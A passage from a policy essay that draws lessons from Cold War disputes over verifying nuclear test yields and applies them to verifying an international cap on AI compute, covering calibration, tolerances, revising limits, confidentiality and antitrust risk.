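Both countries began observing the treaty in 1976, although neither had ratified it. The US Air Force's monitoring centre soon reported Soviet tests far above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel unanimously accepted that the formula needed a site correction, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested, so that it could be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests.

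The smaller correction made legal tests near the limit look like violations. The US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations in the 1980s. Critics of the treaty thought even the small correction was too generous. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests that had appeared to be around 300 kilotons count as compliant. Each side in the American debate believed the other had chosen its correction for political reasons.

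The seismic evidence favoured the larger correction. *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* (1984) used surface waves, which the deep rock hardly affects, and confirmed a large difference between the sites. The evidence that the Soviet tests had all stayed within the limit was weaker. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated yields of about 155 to 195 kilotons for five large tests, averaging 175. They thought the tests might have been slightly over the limit, or that the correction or the formula might still be slightly off. Raising the correction by another 0.05 would bring the average down to the limit of 150 kilotons.

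Officials also misinterpreted the random error. The government described its estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Defense Department witness told the Senate that a test measured at 150 might therefore, "with 95 percent probability", have been as high as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, noted in 1988 that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or below. Two such tests had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of both measuring that low.

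If a country conducts nuclear tests right at the 150-kiloton limit, about half the yield estimates should come out above it. With twenty such tests, there would be a 92 per cent chance that at least one estimate was 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the estimates for all the Soviet tests were consistent with yields of 150 kilotons or less.

It compared the problem to a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, where the police ignore a reading of 58.7 but ticket drivers above 65. By that standard, a measured yield of 180 to 190 kilotons would justify a finding that a violation had probably occurred. A country still could not safely test at 180 kilotons, because random error could just as easily push the measurement well above 200. For a cap of 700,000 H100e, the range equivalent to 180 to 190 kilotons is 840,000 to 887,000 H100e.

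The two governments had already agreed on a different kind of tolerance, under which one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations. This was reasonable for bombs, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly. It would be much harder to justify for chip purchases, because a developer should know how many chips it bought.

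### The joint experiment of 1988

The Reagan administration wanted to replace distant seismic stations with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The administration claimed accuracy within a factor of 1.3. But van der Vink and Paine note that misjudging the distance to the bomb by a metre could change the result by about 50 kilotons. The Office of Technology Assessment also thought that seismic methods could do about as well after calibration at the Soviet site.

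Specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 and devised a way to compare the methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Each country would explode a bomb at its own site while both countries measured the explosion.

The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX, the method the United States preferred, gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons for the first test, in Nevada in August 1988. Those readings were above the treaty limit. American officials insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit, and given CORRTEX's margin of error, it may well have been. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, using the method that Washington considered unreliable.

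The second test took place in Kazakhstan that September. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom calculated a yield of 113 kilotons from seismic waves, very close to the on-site measurements. The White House instead concluded, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1988), that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and should allow Moscow to accept its routine use.

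A new protocol gave each country the right to measure the other's larger tests on site. In 1990 the US government stopped repeating the charge of "likely" violations, the Senate approved the treaty unanimously, and it took effect that December. But the Soviet Union had conducted its last test in October, so the United States never measured a Soviet test under the protocol.

Van der Vink and Paine conclude that officials who opposed a complete test ban had exaggerated the measurement problem to delay one. Paine was not neutral, since he worked for an environmental group that had sued for the release of test data. But a former Pentagon official who opposed a ban also wrote that some in the government valued CORRTEX because discussing it used up time.

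### Calibrating before anyone is accused

A verifier could easily make the Nevada mistake with chips. Using the average for Nvidia chips to convert the power of the earlier Trainium2 fleet gave 820,000 H100e instead of 656,000. Under a cap of 700,000 H100e, that mistake would be enough for a formal finding even with a tolerance of two standard errors. More metering would not correct it, because the power reading was accurate and the error came from the conversion.

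The remedy is to test the conversion on known quantities. The 1974 treaty required each country to disclose the yields of two tests for each distinct type of ground, but only after ratification. Senators held up ratification partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately, and the two countries did not exchange the data until June 1988. A compute treaty should therefore require calibration before its limits take effect. Inspectors from both sides could count the chips in a few halls, read the meters and agree on a conversion factor for each type.

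Verifiers should also use their best estimate of the conversion factor, not a deliberately cautious one. The 1977 panel was right to want to avoid missing violations, but it chose a factor that it had reason to think was wrong. Verifiers who want to be strict can set a smaller tolerance instead, which leaves the strictness visible.

The required accuracy needs to be fixed in advance too. In 1974, American officials considered a factor of two good enough. By the late 1980s they wanted a factor of 1.3, and many people suspected they wanted it only because CORRTEX could achieve it.

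### Who may revise weights and limits

A compute treaty would need to set a weight for each new chip, perhaps several times a year. This could be a technical job if the treaty fixed the formula. A neutral body would test the chip, apply the formula and publish the weight before the first delivery.

Changing the weight of a chip already in use is more political. If the body switched its weights from 8-bit speed to total processing performance, the earlier developer with 260,000 B300s would be 41 per cent over a cap of 700,000 without buying any more chips. Such changes should need the parties' approval and a notice period, and should not apply to past declarations.

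The Montreal Protocol has a workable procedure for changing limits. Its members can adjust the weights and limits of listed chemicals by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries. The change binds all members after six months, without another round of ratification. The United States and China would probably insist on a veto over limits, like the one they have in the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues keep the number of parties needed for a change small so that the agreement can respond quickly. However, with a veto, either country could block a tighter limit that it expected to exceed.

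### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Tighter limits may be necessary because a fixed hardware cap loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 700,000 H100e will do in two years what would take 6.3 million today. To cancel this out, the cap would have to fall to about 233,000 after one year and 78,000 after two, and few developers would agree to switch off two-thirds of their chips every year.

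Enforcement also gets harder. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the compute threshold at which a policy stops working. As the threshold falls, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while monitoring known facilities and new chips becomes more expensive but remains workable. At a threefold improvement each year, a violation that takes 100,000 H100e now would take 10,000 in about two years, roughly the size at which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

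One reply is that even an imperfect cap slows progress a lot. By one estimate, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. If algorithms also improved threefold and the two effects multiplied, its effective compute grew 13.5-fold. If its hardware had been frozen, effective compute would have grown threefold, or less if a shortage of chips for experiments had slowed algorithmic research.

Scher and colleagues would add their ban on research, enforced partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This addresses the objection directly, but inspectors would find compliance much harder to verify than a chip count, because an algorithm can fit in an email. Without such a ban, a cap looks more like a delay of a few years than a permanent limit.

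### Who may see the figures

The test ban dispute also shows how secrecy can hinder outside checks. The Soviet Union gave the United States the yields of five past tests, which independent seismologists could have used to check the American correction, but the United States refused to publish them. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Soviet Union had given permission, though the American negotiator denied that the two sides had agreed to release the yields. Researchers instead used yields from a Soviet journal article for four tests recorded by a Norwegian station, and found that seismic estimates matched them to within 30 per cent.

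Under a compute cap, a neutral body could review the full declarations in confidence and publish its findings, much as the IAEA keeps the details of nuclear accounts confidential. It should also publish its chip weights, conversion factors and tolerances, since outsiders can check those without knowing any company's secrets.

Treaty partners may also want to discuss suspected violations in private. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise concerns about compliance with their missile treaties, and either side could explain an oddity or correct a mistake without public embarrassment. The commission worked less well when one side kept denying a violation. The United States complained for years about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government admitted only in 1989 that it was a treaty violation. A similar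 commission for compute would also let each government see the other's figures, which developers might like even less than showing them to a neutral body.

Publishing only national totals would protect companies better, but not completely. If a country had two large developers, each could subtract its own holdings from the total to learn the other's.

### The antitrust lawsuit

Sharing figures among competitors is also a legal risk. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. American law generally protects rivals who lobby for regulation, but a voluntary compute cap in which companies check each other's declarations would look more like a private agreement to limit output.

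Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had guidance, written for health care but used more widely, on when competitors could safely exchange data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to combine data from at least five companies, with none contributing more than 25 per cent. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI accounts for 28 per cent of that and DeepMind for 26 per cent, so even a combined total for all five would have broken the 25 per cent rule.

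The Los Angeles Times reports that Dario Amodei wants the US government to give frontier developers antitrust waivers. Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks safety work does not have to wait for an exemption. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objects that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Under a cap imposed by law, each developer would file its declaration separately with a public agency, which could enforce the cap using current figures and publish older, combined figures. The companies would not have to agree on anything or see each other's numbers, and Gomez's competitors would not set his limit.
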